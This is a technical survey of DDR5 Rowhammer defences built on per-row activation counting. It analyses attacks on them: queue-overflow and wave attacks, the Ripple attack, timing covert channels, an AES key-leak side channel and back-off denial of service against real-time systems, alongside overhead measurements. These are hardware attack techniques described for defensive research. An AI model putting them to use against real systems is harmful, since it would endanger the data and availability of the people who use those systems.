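| Minimum time | Standard DDR5 | With PRAC |
|---|---|---|
| From opening a row to the precharge command (tRAS) | 32 ns | 16 ns |
| From the precharge command to opening another row (tRP) | 16 ns | 36 ns |
| Between activations in the same bank (tRC) | 48 ns | 52 ns |
| From a read to the precharge command (tRTP) | 7.5 ns | 5 ns |
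| From the end of a write to the precharge command (tWR) | 30 ns | 10 ns |
| From opening a row to a read or write (tRCD) | 16 ns | 16 ns |

Closing a row takes 20 nanoseconds longer because the chip must update the counter. But the row remains open during the update, which probably explains why the controller may send the precharge command 16 nanoseconds earlier. The row cycle time therefore rises by only 4 nanoseconds, which reduces the activations an attacker can make per refresh interval from 73 to 67. Ordinary programs can slow down more, because a request for a different row has to wait for the longer precharge. In Woo and colleagues' later work on PrISM, the simulated slowdown ranged from 2.2% to 14%, depending on the memory's data rate.

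### Queues that lose track of aggressors

When an RFM command arrives, the chip has no time to search all the counters for the rows with the highest counts. In a bank with 131,072 rows, opening each row for 52 nanoseconds to read its counter would take 6.8 milliseconds, about a fifth of the refresh window. The chip therefore needs a short queue of rows awaiting preventive refreshes, which an attacker may be able to defeat even without defeating the counters.

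In Panopticon, a row enters an eight-entry queue when a chosen bit of its counter changes, for example after every 128 activations. The chip handles the entries in order during ordinary refresh commands and raises an alert only if the queue overflows. The entries contain row numbers but no counts, so the chip cannot detect that a row in the queue is still under attack.

Qureshi and Qazi exploited this with an attack they call Jailbreak, which fills the queue and then keeps hammering the last row to enter. In the version they analysed, the chip refreshes one victim per refresh command, so protecting each aggressor's victims takes four refresh intervals. The last row waits 32 intervals. At 32 activations per interval, the attacker can add 1,024 activations to the original 128 without causing an overflow, bringing the total to 1,152, nine times the intended limit.

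Panopticon's designers had suggested starting the counters at random values. Qureshi and Qazi calculated that this delays a successful attack by only about 16 seconds on average.

Two of Panopticon's designers commented on a draft, and Qureshi and Qazi acknowledge that the design does not fully specify how a chip should empty its queue. They also analysed a version that empties the queue at every refresh command and uses alerts if it needs more time. It is much safer, but postponing two refreshes still allows 328 activations when the limit is 128. It could also raise many alerts, each of which stops the other banks too.

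Woo and colleagues found two further attacks that use the 180 nanoseconds after an alert. If the chosen bit of a row's counter changes during this time while the queue is full, the row cannot enter the queue, and the chip ignores it until the bit changes again. The attacker can repeat this. In their analysis, a row could receive over 100,000 activations without a preventive refresh of its neighbours when the queue had four entries, and about 25,000 when it had 16.

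Comparing the whole count with the limit, instead of waiting for one bit to change, would let the row enter the queue at its next activation. But an attacker can still fill the queue with other rows and activate the target row only in the short periods after alerts. With a limit of 512, the target row could receive at least 1,283 activations. Lower limits make the problem worse because the attacker can fill the queue with fewer activations.

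### MOAT and QPRAC

MOAT, a design by Qureshi and Qazi, replaces the queue with a single entry per bank. The entry holds a row number and that row's activation count, and a row with a higher count can replace it. A row that passes the lower of two limits, 32 activations by default, becomes eligible for protection during ordinary refresh commands. The chip raises an alert at the higher limit, 64 by default.

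MOAT also resets a row's counter when ordinary refresh reaches the row, so that harmless activations do not accumulate over many refresh windows. As with clearing Graphene's table, an attacker could hammer the row just before and just after a simple reset, because the row's neighbours may not have been refreshed yet.

To prevent this, MOAT refreshes rows in their physical order, in groups of eight. After resetting the counters of one group, it keeps copies of the counts for its last two rows, because those rows can disturb the next group. It can discard the copies once it has refreshed the next group. MOAT needs seven bytes of fast memory per bank, including these copies.

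QPRAC, the design by Woo and colleagues, has a queue of five entries, sorted by count. A row whose count rises above the lowest in the queue replaces that entry. The queue is always full, but this is no longer a weakness because an aggressor that loses its place keeps its count in the DRAM row. If the attacker activates it again, the chip compares its full count with those in the queue, so an aggressor with one of the highest counts returns at once. The queue needs less than 15 bytes per bank.

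An alert stops every bank, so QPRAC has each one refresh the neighbours of its own most active row, even if that row has not reached the back-off threshold. This reduces the number of later alerts but may refresh many rows unnecessarily. *PRACtical* found that, in programs that use memory heavily, an average of only 1.16 of 64 banks needed protection at a time.

### How far a row can pass the back-off threshold

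Even if the chip always chooses the row with the highest count, a row can pass the back-off threshold before the chip protects its neighbours, because the chip handles only a few aggressors per alert and the controller can issue more activations before the next one. A wave or feinting attack exploits this. The attacker raises many rows to the threshold or just below it, then activates them in rounds. Whenever the chip protects the neighbours of one row, the attacker abandons that row and continues with the others.

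Qureshi and Qazi derive a limit for this attack. Suppose that the back-off threshold is 64 and the controller sends one RFM command per alert. An attacker needs 64 × 52, or 3,328, nanoseconds to prepare each row. Alerts can be as little as 582 nanoseconds apart, which leaves room for three activations before the RFM command and one after it. Ordinary refresh leaves 28.64 milliseconds of the refresh window for the attack, so the largest possible number of rows is:

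28.64 ms ÷ (3,328 ns + 582 ns) ≈ 7,325 rows

In each round, the attacker activates every remaining row once. The chip handles one row for every four activations, so three-quarters of the rows survive the round. Their number falls from 7,325 to about 5,494, then 4,120, and so on, and reaches one after about 31 rounds. The attacker can then use the last four activations on the surviving row:

64 + 31 + 4 = 99 activations

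MOAT with a back-off threshold of 64 protects chips with a Rowhammer threshold of 99. The attacker gains little from adding rows, because doubling the number would allow only two or three more rounds.

With four RFM commands per alert, the attacker can make seven activations between alerts, but the chip mitigates four aggressor rows each time. Only three-sevenths of the rows therefore remain after each round, and the limit falls to 82. Qureshi and Qazi still prefer one command per alert because the pauses are shorter.

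The table shows the lowest Rowhammer thresholds that the two designs can protect, by their designers' calculations:

| Design | Back-off threshold | 1 RFM per alert | 2 RFMs per alert | 4 RFMs per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPRAC | 1 | 44 | 29 | 22 |
| MOAT | 32 | 69 | 56 | 50 |
| QPRAC | 32 | 71 | 58 | 52 |
| MOAT | 64 | 99 | 87 | 82 |
| MOAT | 128 | 161 | 150 | 145 |
| QPRAC | 256 | 289 | 279 | 274 |

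The two teams modelled the attack somewhat differently, but their results at a back-off threshold of 32 agree closely. Woo and colleagues include up to two extra activations that preventive refreshes can cause in the surviving row. They reject the claim that UPRAC, an earlier design, can protect thresholds between 10 and 17, because the analysis behind it left out these activations and the final burst on a single row. Canpolat and colleagues put the lowest threshold that PRAC can protect at 20, close to QPRAC's 22.

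On current chips, the excess is small compared with the threshold. If the back-off threshold were 4,800, an attacker would have time to prepare only about 114 rows, and the same formula gives an excess of about 21 activations. That setting would be safe for a chip with a Rowhammer threshold of 5,000, the low end of the range cited for DDR5.

According to Canpolat and colleagues, the standard allows a back-off threshold of 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the Rowhammer threshold. If the Rowhammer threshold is 5,000 activations, the 90% setting leaves a margin of 500, most of which can cover errors in measuring the threshold. The 100% setting leaves no margin for those errors or for activations an attacker adds after reaching the back-off threshold. If the Rowhammer threshold is 100, even the 70% setting would be slightly too high, because an attacker could add about 35 activations to the first 70.

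These limits apply to designs tested in calculations and simulations. A manufacturer's chip could use a different queue and have flaws that neither analysis covers.

### Counting at the victim row

PVAC counts the disturbance a row receives from its neighbours, whereas PRAC counts the row's own activations. When the controller opens a row, the chip resets that row's counter, since opening the row restores its charge. It then adds one to the counters of the two nearest rows on each side.

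Suppose an attacker activates rows 0, 1, 3 and 4, each 25 times. PRAC's counter for each of these rows shows 25, while PVAC's counter for row 2 shows 100, the number of times nearby rows have disturbed it. To guarantee the same protection, a PRAC chip would have to raise an alert when any row's count reached about a quarter of the victim's limit.

Wave attacks widen the difference. If a victim can withstand 128 disturbances, PVAC can use a back-off threshold of 85 with one RFM command per alert, while PRAC needs a threshold of 3. If the victim can withstand 2,048 disturbances, the thresholds are 2,015 for PVAC and 495 for PRAC.

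This comparison probably exaggerates PVAC's advantage, because it assumes that a row two positions away disturbs the victim as much as an adjacent row does. In the Half-Double experiments on a DDR4 module, more distant rows had to be activated over 200 times as often as adjacent rows to flip a bit on their own. If only the two adjacent rows mattered, PVAC would still have an advantage in double-sided hammering, but PRAC's limit would be about half of PVAC's instead of a quarter.

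PVAC has to update five counters at every activation, which would be far too slow if they were stored in five separate data rows. It therefore keeps them in a small separate block of DRAM that takes 64 KB per bank, the same as the one-byte counters in CnC-PRAC. The chip can update the counters there in 35.1 nanoseconds while it serves a program's memory requests, so PVAC can keep the standard DDR5 timings. Spare rows between the counter rows protect the counters from Rowhammer.

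Chronus also moves the counters to a separate block, but it still counts activations of the aggressor row. It prevents the wave attack differently, by letting the chip request as many preventive refreshes as it needs and removing the minimum number of activations required before the next alert. This requires changing the back-off rules in the standard. CnC-PRAC saves energy by combining up to four updates to counters in the same row. It lowers the back-off threshold from 32 to 28 to allow for pending updates.

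### Refreshes, distant rows and long openings

A refresh opens a row, so QPRAC counts every preventive refresh as an activation of the refreshed row. According to *PVAC*, standard PRAC also counts ordinary refreshes but resets a counter only during an RFM command, so every counter rises by one per refresh window even in an idle bank. At a back-off threshold of 64, the counters reach the limit after about two seconds. In a model with four RFM commands per alert, the resulting series of alerts reduced the available memory bandwidth from 92% to 21% for one refresh window. At a threshold of 4,000, an idle bank would take about two minutes to reach the limit. MOAT avoids the accumulation by resetting counters at ordinary refreshes, and PVAC avoids it by resetting a row's counter whenever the row opens.

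The counters also do not protect rows more than two positions from an aggressor. Qureshi describes a Ripple Attack that keeps activating one row while the chip repeatedly refreshes its four nearest neighbours. Rows further away get no preventive refreshes, so small disturbances can accumulate there. In his example, disturbance halves with each additional position, and the chip refreshes the four neighbours every 1,000 activations. After 256,000 activations, the row three positions away has received as much disturbance as an adjacent row would from 64,000.

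Qureshi calculates that the attack can cause 3 to 78 times the disturbance that PRAC is supposed to allow, depending on the assumptions. The Half-Double measurements suggest that disturbance declines much more steeply with distance in at least one DDR4 module, which would make the attack far weaker there. However, Qureshi points to an earlier study of LPDDR4 chips that found bit flips up to six rows from the aggressor. The danger therefore depends on how quickly disturbance weakens with distance in a particular chip.

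A PRAC counter rises by only one when a row closes, however long the row was open. MOAT, QPRAC and PVAC all exclude RowPress, which exploits long open times, from their security guarantees, so a threshold of 99 in the table applies only to repeated activation. To address RowPress, Woo and colleagues suggest limiting how long a row can stay open, while Qureshi and Qazi propose changing the chip's circuits to separate the open row from the row buffer.

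### Adoption in DDR5 products

PRAC is optional in the DDR5 standard. In their 2026 work on PrISM, Woo and colleagues call PRAC's commercial adoption uncertain because it affects speed and chip area. They expect wider use in DDR6, where PRAC may become mandatory according to discussions at a 2024 workshop on DRAM security.

PRAC works only if the chip has the counters and the controller uses the longer timings and answers alerts with RFM commands. The desktop processors that Jattke and colleagues recorded in *McSee* sent no RFM commands, though those tests concerned the older rules, under which the controller decides when to send them. Phoenix later flipped bits in SK Hynix modules made as late as the end of 2024, which suggests that per-row counters were not protecting them. A DDR5 system may therefore not use PRAC even if its memory was made after JEDEC's update. Buyers need to confirm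 that both the module and the processor support it and that the firmware has turned it on.

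## Timing leaks and denial of service through back-off

With per-row activation counting (PRAC), a chip protects its data by making the memory controller pause. Other programs can detect the pause and learn something about the program that caused it, and a malicious program can trigger pauses on purpose to slow the others down. Neither attack flips bits, so a design can fully meet its Rowhammer guarantee and still be vulnerable to both.

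### What a pause reveals

An alert stops every bank on the memory channel. A program on another processor core can therefore detect it by repeatedly reading its own data and timing each read, even if the data are in a different bank from the row that caused the alert. In simulations reported in *When Mitigations Backfire* (Woo, Qu and colleagues, 2025), reads that coincided with an alert took 545 nanoseconds on average with one refresh management (RFM) command per alert, 976 with two and 1,669 with four. Such a slow read shows that some row on the channel has just reached the back-off threshold.

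Two cooperating programs can use these delays as a covert channel to communicate when the system should keep them apart. An attacker can also use the delays as a side channel to learn information from a program that is not cooperating. Woo, Qu and colleagues demonstrated both in a set of attacks called PRACLeak.

In their simplest covert channel, the sender transmits a 1 by hammering a row until it triggers an alert, and a 0 by doing nothing. The channel carried 41.4 kilobits per second at a back-off threshold of 256 and 10.9 at 1,024. Each activation took about 88 nanoseconds, so at a threshold of 4,800 the channel would carry about 2.4 kilobits per second.

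The programs can send more if they both have data in the same row, which is possible because a row may hold eight kilobytes while the operating system hands out memory in four-kilobyte pages. Suppose the threshold is 256 and the sender activates the row 100 times. The receiver then activates it until an alert comes, which takes 156 activations, and subtracts 156 from 256 to recover the number 100. Each transmission can carry eight bits instead of one, which raised the rate to 123.6 kilobits per second.

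Woo, Qu and colleagues used the same subtraction to attack AES, a common encryption method. They targeted an older type of AES program that looks up values in tables, at positions that depend on the secret key and the text to encrypt. One table spans 16 DRAM rows. The attacker chooses the texts, keeping the first byte constant and varying the others, so one of the 16 rows receives about twice as many activations as the rest. That row's position depends on the first byte of the key.

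In one simulated run, 200 encryptions activated the busiest of the 16 rows 207 times. The attacker then activated the 16 rows in turn until an alert came, after 49 more activations of the busiest row had brought its total to 256. That row's position gave four of the eight bits in one byte of the key. Repeating the attack for all 16 bytes gives 64 of the key's 128 bits.

The attacker must share DRAM rows with the tables and keep removing the tables from the cache while the encryption runs. Cryptographers already knew that programs using such tables leak their keys through the cache, so the experiment adds little danger for software that avoids them. It does show that an alert can reveal how often another program used a particular row.

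### LeakyHammer and website identification

Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues (2025) describe attacks they call LeakyHammer in *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses*. They too simulated their attacks, since PRAC and RFM are optional in DDR5. One covert channel carried 38.6 kilobits per second with PRAC at a back-off threshold of 128. Another carried 48.6 kilobits per second with ordinary RFM, which the controller sends after a set number of activations in a bank. RFM commands come more often than PRAC alerts, but other programs disturb their timing more easily.

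When the researchers added interference about ten times as intense as four memory-heavy programs would cause, the PRAC channel still carried 27.8 kilobits per second and the RFM channel 46.2. Sending one RFM command per alert instead of four made alerts hard to distinguish from ordinary refreshes and reduced the PRAC channel's rate to 10.9 kilobits per second. But refreshes come at regular times, so the receiver could filter them out and bring the rate back up to 21.5.

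These channels are much slower than DRAMA, an earlier attack that detects whether another program has changed the open row in a bank. Bostancı and colleagues put DRAMA's capacity at 2.1 megabits per second, over 50 times that of the PRAC channel. However, LeakyHammer does not require the two programs to use the same bank, and it still works when the controller closes every row immediately after use, a common defence against DRAMA.

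In a side-channel experiment, the team tried to identify which of 11 websites a browser was loading. They recorded the browser's memory accesses 50 times per site and replayed them in the simulator while an observer timed the alerts. The best of several standard machine-learning models identified the right site 80% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing.

This test assumed a Rowhammer threshold of 64, at which ordinary browsing causes many alerts. At thresholds in the thousands, browsing would cause far fewer, especially if the chip resets its counters at ordinary refreshes. The covert channels are a more immediate concern because the sender can cause alerts deliberately at any threshold.

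Target row refresh avoids this leak by doing its work during ordinary refresh commands, and PARA avoids it because an attacker cannot reliably trigger its random refreshes. In defences that do leak, shortening the pause hardly helps, because the channel disappeared only when the pause was under 10 nanoseconds, and refreshing one aggressor's neighbours takes at least 192 nanoseconds.

### How much time an attacker can force into pauses

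Suppose that an attacker hammers one row at full speed, with 52 nanoseconds between activations. If the back-off threshold is B and each alert brings N RFM commands of 350 nanoseconds each, the memory is paused for this share of the time:

350N ÷ (52B + 350N)

At a threshold of 64, the attacker needs 3.3 microseconds to cause each alert. One RFM command then pauses the memory for 0.35 microseconds, or 9.5% of the total time.

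Spreading the attack over several banks can cause more alerts. *BreakHammer* (Canpolat, Yağlıkçı and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum time between activations in different DDR5 banks as 5 nanoseconds, so about ten banks can work at full speed together. If the attacker staggers the banks so that their alerts come one after another, 5 replaces 52 in the formula. This gives an upper limit that applies only if each alert resets just the row that caused it. QPRAC protects the busiest row in every bank at each alert, which would also reset the attacker's other rows and remove most of the gain.

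The minimum time between alerts also limits the share of time the pauses can take up. With one RFM command per alert, alerts are at least 582 nanoseconds apart and each pause lasts 350 nanoseconds, so pauses take up at most 60% of the time. With four, alerts are at least 1,788 nanoseconds apart and each pause lasts 1,400 nanoseconds, so the limit is 78%.

| Back-off threshold | One bank, 1 RFM per alert | One bank, 4 RFMs per alert | Many banks, 1 RFM per alert | Many banks, 4 RFMs per alert |
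|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 9.5% | 30% | 52% | 78% |
| 128 | 5.0% | 17% | 35% | 69% |
| 1,024 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4,800 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 5.5% |

Canpolat and colleagues report much larger losses in their 2024 analysis of PRAC. They calculate that an attacker can take up to 94% of the memory's throughput. In simulations of 60 sets of programs, the attack reduced system performance by 86.8% on average and by 94.5% at worst, a slowdown of about 18 times.

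Their figures are not directly comparable with the table, which counts only the pauses and not the time the attacker's own requests occupy the memory between them. Even so, the table suggests that losses near 90% require a very low threshold. On a chip with a back-off threshold of 4,800, pauses alone could take only a few per cent of the time.

### JENGA and missed deadlines

Back-off can cause a serious delay even when the average delay is small. An attacker can bring many rows to just below the alert threshold, then trigger their alerts in quick succession while another program is running. *JENGA* (Abgrall, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) uses this attack against real-time systems, such as those in aircraft and medical devices, which must finish each task by a deadline. Designers of these systems calculate each task's worst-case execution time and reserve at least that much time for it.

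In JENGA, the attacker controls a low-priority task, which activates neighbouring rows in its own memory until each is one activation short of the threshold. The task's last access brings one row to the threshold and causes the first alert. The chip then refreshes that row's neighbours, and because each refresh counts as an activation, a neighbour reaches the threshold in turn. The next alert cannot come until the controller has opened another row. By then the victim task is running, so its own memory accesses keep the cascade going.

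With one RFM command per alert, each alert delays the victim by up to 365 nanoseconds, including the time to reopen its row. If the attacker has prepared 1,000 rows and the victim makes 1,000 activations, the added delay can reach 365 microseconds.

Abgrall and colleagues simulated a single processor core without caches running standard test programs for real-time systems, with a threshold of 128. The attack delayed tasks by up to 200% of their worst-case execution time. In a separate test, they started every counter in the bank one below the threshold, which lengthened one program's run by 249%. A program that made only seven memory accesses was barely affected, as were some programs that ran so long that even 65,000 extra alerts added little to their total time.

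A high threshold does not necessarily prevent this attack. Preparing 1,000 rows takes about 7 milliseconds at a threshold of 128 and 250 milliseconds at 4,800, and the attacker can spread the work over many turns on the processor. However, the researchers assume that ordinary refreshes do not reset the counters. If they do, as in the MOAT design, the attacker has less than one refresh window to prepare the rows. At a threshold of 4,800, that is enough time to prepare little more than 100 rows, which cause about 40 microseconds of delay.

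The attacker must also know the counter values and the arrangement of rows. The simulation left out the counts that ordinary refreshes add, on the assumption that an attacker could compensate for them. Real chips would also break up the cascade, because rows in different subarrays may not count as neighbours.

Abgrall and colleagues derive an upper limit on the added delay, which was above every execution time they measured under attack. Designers can prevent missed deadlines by reserving that much time, but for some programs the limit was far above the actual delay, so much of the reserved time would be wasted.

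### Preventive refreshes on a fixed schedule

Woo, Qu and colleagues propose TPRAC, a defence in which the controller sends RFM commands at fixed times, whatever the programs are doing. At each command, the chip protects the neighbours of the busiest row in every bank. If the commands come often enough, no row reaches the back-off threshold, so an attacker has no alerts to observe or provoke and can learn nothing about program activity from the remaining pauses.

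The interval must be short enough to withstand a wave attack, which raises many rows together. With one RFM command per refresh interval, an attacker could bring a row to at most 572 activations if the chip resets its counters every refresh window, or 736 if it does not. At a Rowhammer threshold of 1,024, one command every 6.2 microseconds is enough. In simulations, TPRAC had these costs compared with PRAC without alerts:

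| Rowhammer threshold | Average slowdown | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1,024 | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 512 | 6.5% | 10.4% |
| 128 | 22.6% | 44.3% |

Bostancı and colleagues tested a similar fixed schedule and measured a slowdown of 7.0% at a threshold of 1,024 and 94.5% at 64. Their baseline had no Rowhammer defence, which may account for part of the difference at 1,024.

Starting each counter at a random value made alerts less predictable and cut the covert channel's capacity by 86%, but it also made alerts more frequent. The slowdown was 16.0% at a threshold of 1,024 and 46.6% at 64, so random starting values are worth considering only at very low thresholds, where a fixed schedule slows the system even more.

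At thresholds of several thousand, a fixed schedule stops both the leaks and the provoked alerts with little overhead. It would still interrupt real-time tasks, as Abgrall and colleagues object, but designers can plan for interruptions at a known rate much more easily than for a cascade, provided the schedule also allows for the activations that preventive refreshes add.

### Pausing one bank or throttling one program

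Another approach is to pause only the banks that need protection. *PRACtical* adds a register to the chip that identifies these banks, and a new command that pauses them. In simulation, an aggressive attack then slowed the system by less than 6%. The approach requires a change to the standard, because a PRAC alert does not identify the bank.

Programs that share the paused bank can still observe the delay. Closing the leak would also require giving each user separate banks, which does not work with PRAC's current commands because they stop all banks. Abgrall and colleagues note that JENGA would still be possible if the attacker and victim shared a bank.

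BreakHammer slows down the program that causes the pauses and leaves the pauses themselves unchanged. It keeps a score for each hardware thread, the part of a processor core that runs one stream of instructions. At each alert, it divides one point among the threads in proportion to their activations since the previous alert. A thread becomes a suspect if its score is at least 32 and more than 65% above the average. The processor then lets that thread have only a tenth of the usual number of memory requests waiting, and restores the full number after the thread has behaved normally for a whole 64-millisecond period.

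Suppose one of four threads makes 90% of the activations. After 36 alerts it has 32.4 points, while the average is 9, so BreakHammer slows it down. Canpolat and colleagues simulated 90 groups of four programs, each with one attacker, using eight different Rowhammer defences. BreakHammer improved performance by 90.1% on average and reduced the memory's energy use by 55.7%. Its circuits would take up about 0.0002% of a server processor.

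An attacker with many threads can avoid suspicion by raising the average. If the attacker controls half of all threads, each one can cause 4.71 times as many preventive actions as an average harmless thread without becoming a suspect. By the researchers' formula, an attacker with more than about 61% of the threads would never become a suspect at the 65% setting. The researchers state that defeating BreakHammer takes over 90% of the threads, but that figure assumes a much stricter 5% setting, which could also flag more harmless programs.

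BreakHammer would slow covert channels, since LeakyHammer's sender may cause over 1,000 alerts in 64 milliseconds. It would do little against the AES attack, which needs only one alert for each byte of the key.

JENGA could even make BreakHammer's scoring count against the victim. BreakHammer clears its activation counts after every alert, so the attacker would receive points only for the first alert. The victim's accesses trigger the rest of the cascade, and BreakHammer would assign most of the points for those later alerts to the victim.

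## Speed, energy and area costs as thresholds fall

Rowhammer defences slow down even computers that nobody is attacking. Most add little overhead on current chips but more as the Rowhammer threshold falls. Much of the overhead of per-row activation counting (PRAC), however, is the same at a threshold of 10,000 as at 1,000.

### How researchers measure the cost

Researchers simulate most of these defences because they cannot buy products that contain them. In their 2024 analysis of PRAC, Canpolat and colleagues used Ramulator 2.0, an open-source program that models a memory system cycle by cycle, and a tool that estimates energy. Their simulated computer had four cores running at 4.2 GHz, 8 megabytes of cache and 64 banks of DDR5. It ran programs from standard test suites for general computing, databases, media processing and cloud storage.

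The researchers sorted the programs by how often they cause a row conflict, which is a request for one row in a bank where a different row is open. They formed 60 groups of four programs, ranging from many conflicts to few.

They measure performance with weighted speedup. For each of the four programs, they divide its speed in the group by its speed alone, then add the results. If each program runs at 60% of its solo speed, the total is 2.4. If a defence reduces this to 54%, the total falls to 2.16, a slowdown of 10%.

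None of the programs in these groups tries to hammer rows or trigger the defence. In an adversarial test, one core runs an attack instead. At a threshold of 128, PRAC's average slowdown was 10.1% without an attacker and 18.4% with one.

Each core in the simulations executed only 100 million instructions, which takes 24 milliseconds at one instruction per cycle, less than a DDR5 refresh window. A run this short can miss effects that build up slowly, such as the counts that ordinary refreshes add in *PVAC*'s model of an idle bank.

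### The two costs of per-row counting

PRAC slows programs in two ways: closing a row takes longer, and alerts pause the memory.

The slower closing mainly affects row conflicts, where the controller must close one row before opening another. It adds no delay if the right row is already open, or if the previous row was closed long enough ago for the update to have finished. In a conflict, a program normally waits 16 nanoseconds for the old row to close, 16 for the new row to open and 16 for the first data. PRAC raises the first wait to 36 nanoseconds, so the total rises from 48 to 68, or by 42%. The increase is the same at every threshold.

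To separate the two costs, Canpolat and colleagues simulated PRAC with its longer timings and with ordinary ones:

| Threshold | Slowdown with PRAC's timings | Slowdown with ordinary timings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 0.002% |
| 64 | 11.8% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 79.6% |

At a threshold of 1,000, the longer timings cause almost all of the slowdown, because ordinary programs rarely activate a row often enough to trigger an alert. The slowdown was about the same at 4,800 and 10,000, so the longer timings would slow systems with current memory too.

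At a threshold of 20, the chip must use a back-off threshold of 1 to withstand a wave attack, so a single activation can cause an alert. One group of programs had 11.9 alerts per million cycles at a threshold of 64 and 129 at a threshold of 20. If these are cycles of the 4.2 GHz processor, the 1.4-microsecond pauses for the 129 alerts take up about 76% of the time.

### A test on real processors

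Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware*, measured a much smaller slowdown from PRAC's longer timings. They set these timings in the firmware of desktop computers with recent Intel processors, then ran the SPEC CPU2017 test programs on eight cores. The average slowdown was 1.06% and the worst was 3.28%. The memory did not count activations or raise alerts, so the test covers only the longer timings. At thresholds of 1,000 or more, these timings account for nearly all of the slowdown in benign programs.

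The team traced part of the difference to an error in the simulator. PRAC lengthens some timings and shortens others, but the code used in the Chronus study applied only the increases. Correcting this reduced the simulated slowdown from 9.7% to 5.8%. The 2024 figure of 9.9% came from the same simulator and is probably affected by the same error.

The measured slowdown closely followed the number of row conflicts, averaging 0.06% in the programs with the fewest conflicts and 2.25% in those with the most. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that controllers close each row soon after using it. On an Intel server processor, this policy caused the fewest conflicts and made conflict-heavy programs 2.13% faster than keeping rows open did. They could not set PRAC's timings on that processor, so the policy's benefit with PRAC is an inference.

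Woo and colleagues object that the desktop test put little load on the memory. Its eight cores shared two memory channels and had 8.5 megabytes of cache each, whereas servers commonly have 8 to 16 cores per channel and about 2 megabytes of cache per core. When they simulated eight cores on one channel at the same data rate, SPEC CPU2017 slowed by 3.7%.

With a wider set of programs, Woo and colleagues found that the slowdown grew with memory speed, from 2.2% at 3,200 million transfers per second to 14% at 8,000 million. At the higher rate, the controller can open rows in different banks in quicker succession, but each counter update takes just as long.

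Simulation results differ even at the same data rate. At 3,200 million transfers per second, *PRACtical* reports an average timing-related slowdown of 6%, nearly three times the result of Woo and colleagues. A desktop computer would probably slow down by about 1%, much less than the 8.4% slowdown from tripling the refresh rate on another system. A busy server with fast memory could slow down several times as much as the desktop, but these studies didn't measure one.

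### Slowdown and energy compared

The next table gives average results for benign programs from the 2024 simulations by Canpolat and colleagues. The ranges and limits follow from their comparisons between defences. They measure the threshold in activations of a single aggressor row. Periodic RFM is refresh management without PRAC's counters and alerts.

| Defence | Slowdown at 1,000 | Slowdown at 128 | Slowdown at 64 | Slowdown at 20 | Extra DRAM energy at 1,000 | Extra DRAM energy at 20 |
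|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphene | 0.03% | 0.03% to 6.9% | 6.9% | Below 53% | 0.01% | 33% |
| Hydra | 0.2% | 10.1% to 15.4% | 15.4% | Below 53% | 0.3% | 63% |
| Periodic RFM | 2.1% | Above 2.1% | Above 2.3% | 53% | 3.2% | About 4-fold |
| PRAC | 9.9% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 84.7% | 18.5% | About 13-fold |

PARA was about as slow as PRAC at a threshold of 1,000 and slower below that. Graphene and Hydra added almost no overhead at 1,000 because they leave the memory's timings unchanged and rarely need to refresh anything. PRAC used much more energy even at that threshold, mainly because of its longer timings. Its energy overhead rose only slightly, to 20.8%, at a threshold of 64.

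Periodic RFM has high overhead at low thresholds because the controller sends the commands whether or not any row is under attack. To protect a chip with a threshold of 32, it would have to send them more than once every four activations.

Results for the same defence can differ greatly between studies. In this simulation, Hydra slowed programs by more than 10% at a threshold of 128, but in the simulations in *CoMeT* it slowed them by 5.66% at a threshold of 125. Small differences between defences are therefore meaningful only when the results come from the same study.

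Woo and colleagues tested thresholds of 1,000, 500 and 250, counting activations of each of two aggressors. They simulated eight cores with the fastest memory mentioned above, which explains PRAC's higher cost:

| Defence | Programs | Slowdown at 1,000 | Slowdown at 500 | Slowdown at 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAC | All | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| PRAC | Many row conflicts | About 22% | About 22% | About 22% |
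| MINT with RFM | All | Below 1.4% | 3.8% | 10.7% |
| MINT with RFM | Many row conflicts | 1.4% | 7.1% | 17.5% |

At a threshold of 500, MINT allows 24 activations between RFM commands. At full speed, these activations take 1,152 nanoseconds and each command takes another 350, so the commands take up about 23% of the time. At a threshold of 250, the share rises to 40%. Most programs lose less time than this because they do not use the memory constantly. At 250, MINT was still faster than PRAC on average, but slower for several memory-heavy programs.

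### Storage and chip area

Graphene avoids most of the slowdown by using more storage in the processor, and the amount doubles each time the threshold halves. In the table below, the Graphene values are scaled up from Qureshi's estimate of 8.4 kilobytes at a threshold of 500. The PRAC values assume 65,536 rows per bank and counters just large enough to reach the threshold. The values for Mithril, a tracker inside DRAM that relies on RFM, come from comparisons by Woo and colleagues.

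| Defence | Location | Storage per bank at 1,000 | Storage per bank at lower thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARA | Memory controller | No tracker | No tracker |
| Graphene | Memory controller | 4.2 KB | 8.4 KB at 500, 34 KB at 125, 66 KB at 64 |
| Mithril with RFM | DRAM chip | 3.7 KB | 12.5 KB at 500 |
| MINT | DRAM chip | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| PRAC | DRAM cells | 80 KB | 72 KB at 500, 56 KB at 125 and 64 |

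PRAC's counters need fewer bits as the threshold falls. Its 80 kilobytes of counters also take up far less space than the same amount of the fast memory that Graphene needs. Hydra keeps its row counters in DRAM too, but according to Lin and colleagues, it also needs about 1,000 group counters per bank and a cache of 8,000 entries per channel in the processor.

PRAC needs area for the circuits that update its counters as well as for the counters themselves. Woo and colleagues cite a Samsung estimate that together these would enlarge the core of a DRAM chip by about 9%. The estimate comes from early work on DSAC, a competing tracker, and predates the final standard, so the area in a finished product could be quite different. Even an increase of a few per cent would matter to manufacturers, who compete closely on price.

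### Updating counters in parallel

Chronus avoids the extra delay by moving the counters out of the data rows. Each bank gets an extra 64-row block, which adds 0.05% to its capacity and holds a one-byte counter for each of 131,072 rows. While the chip opens a data row, it also opens the matching counter row and updates the counter. The update circuit has only 96 transistors. It takes 0.6 nanoseconds, so the chip can finish the update within the ordinary row cycle time.

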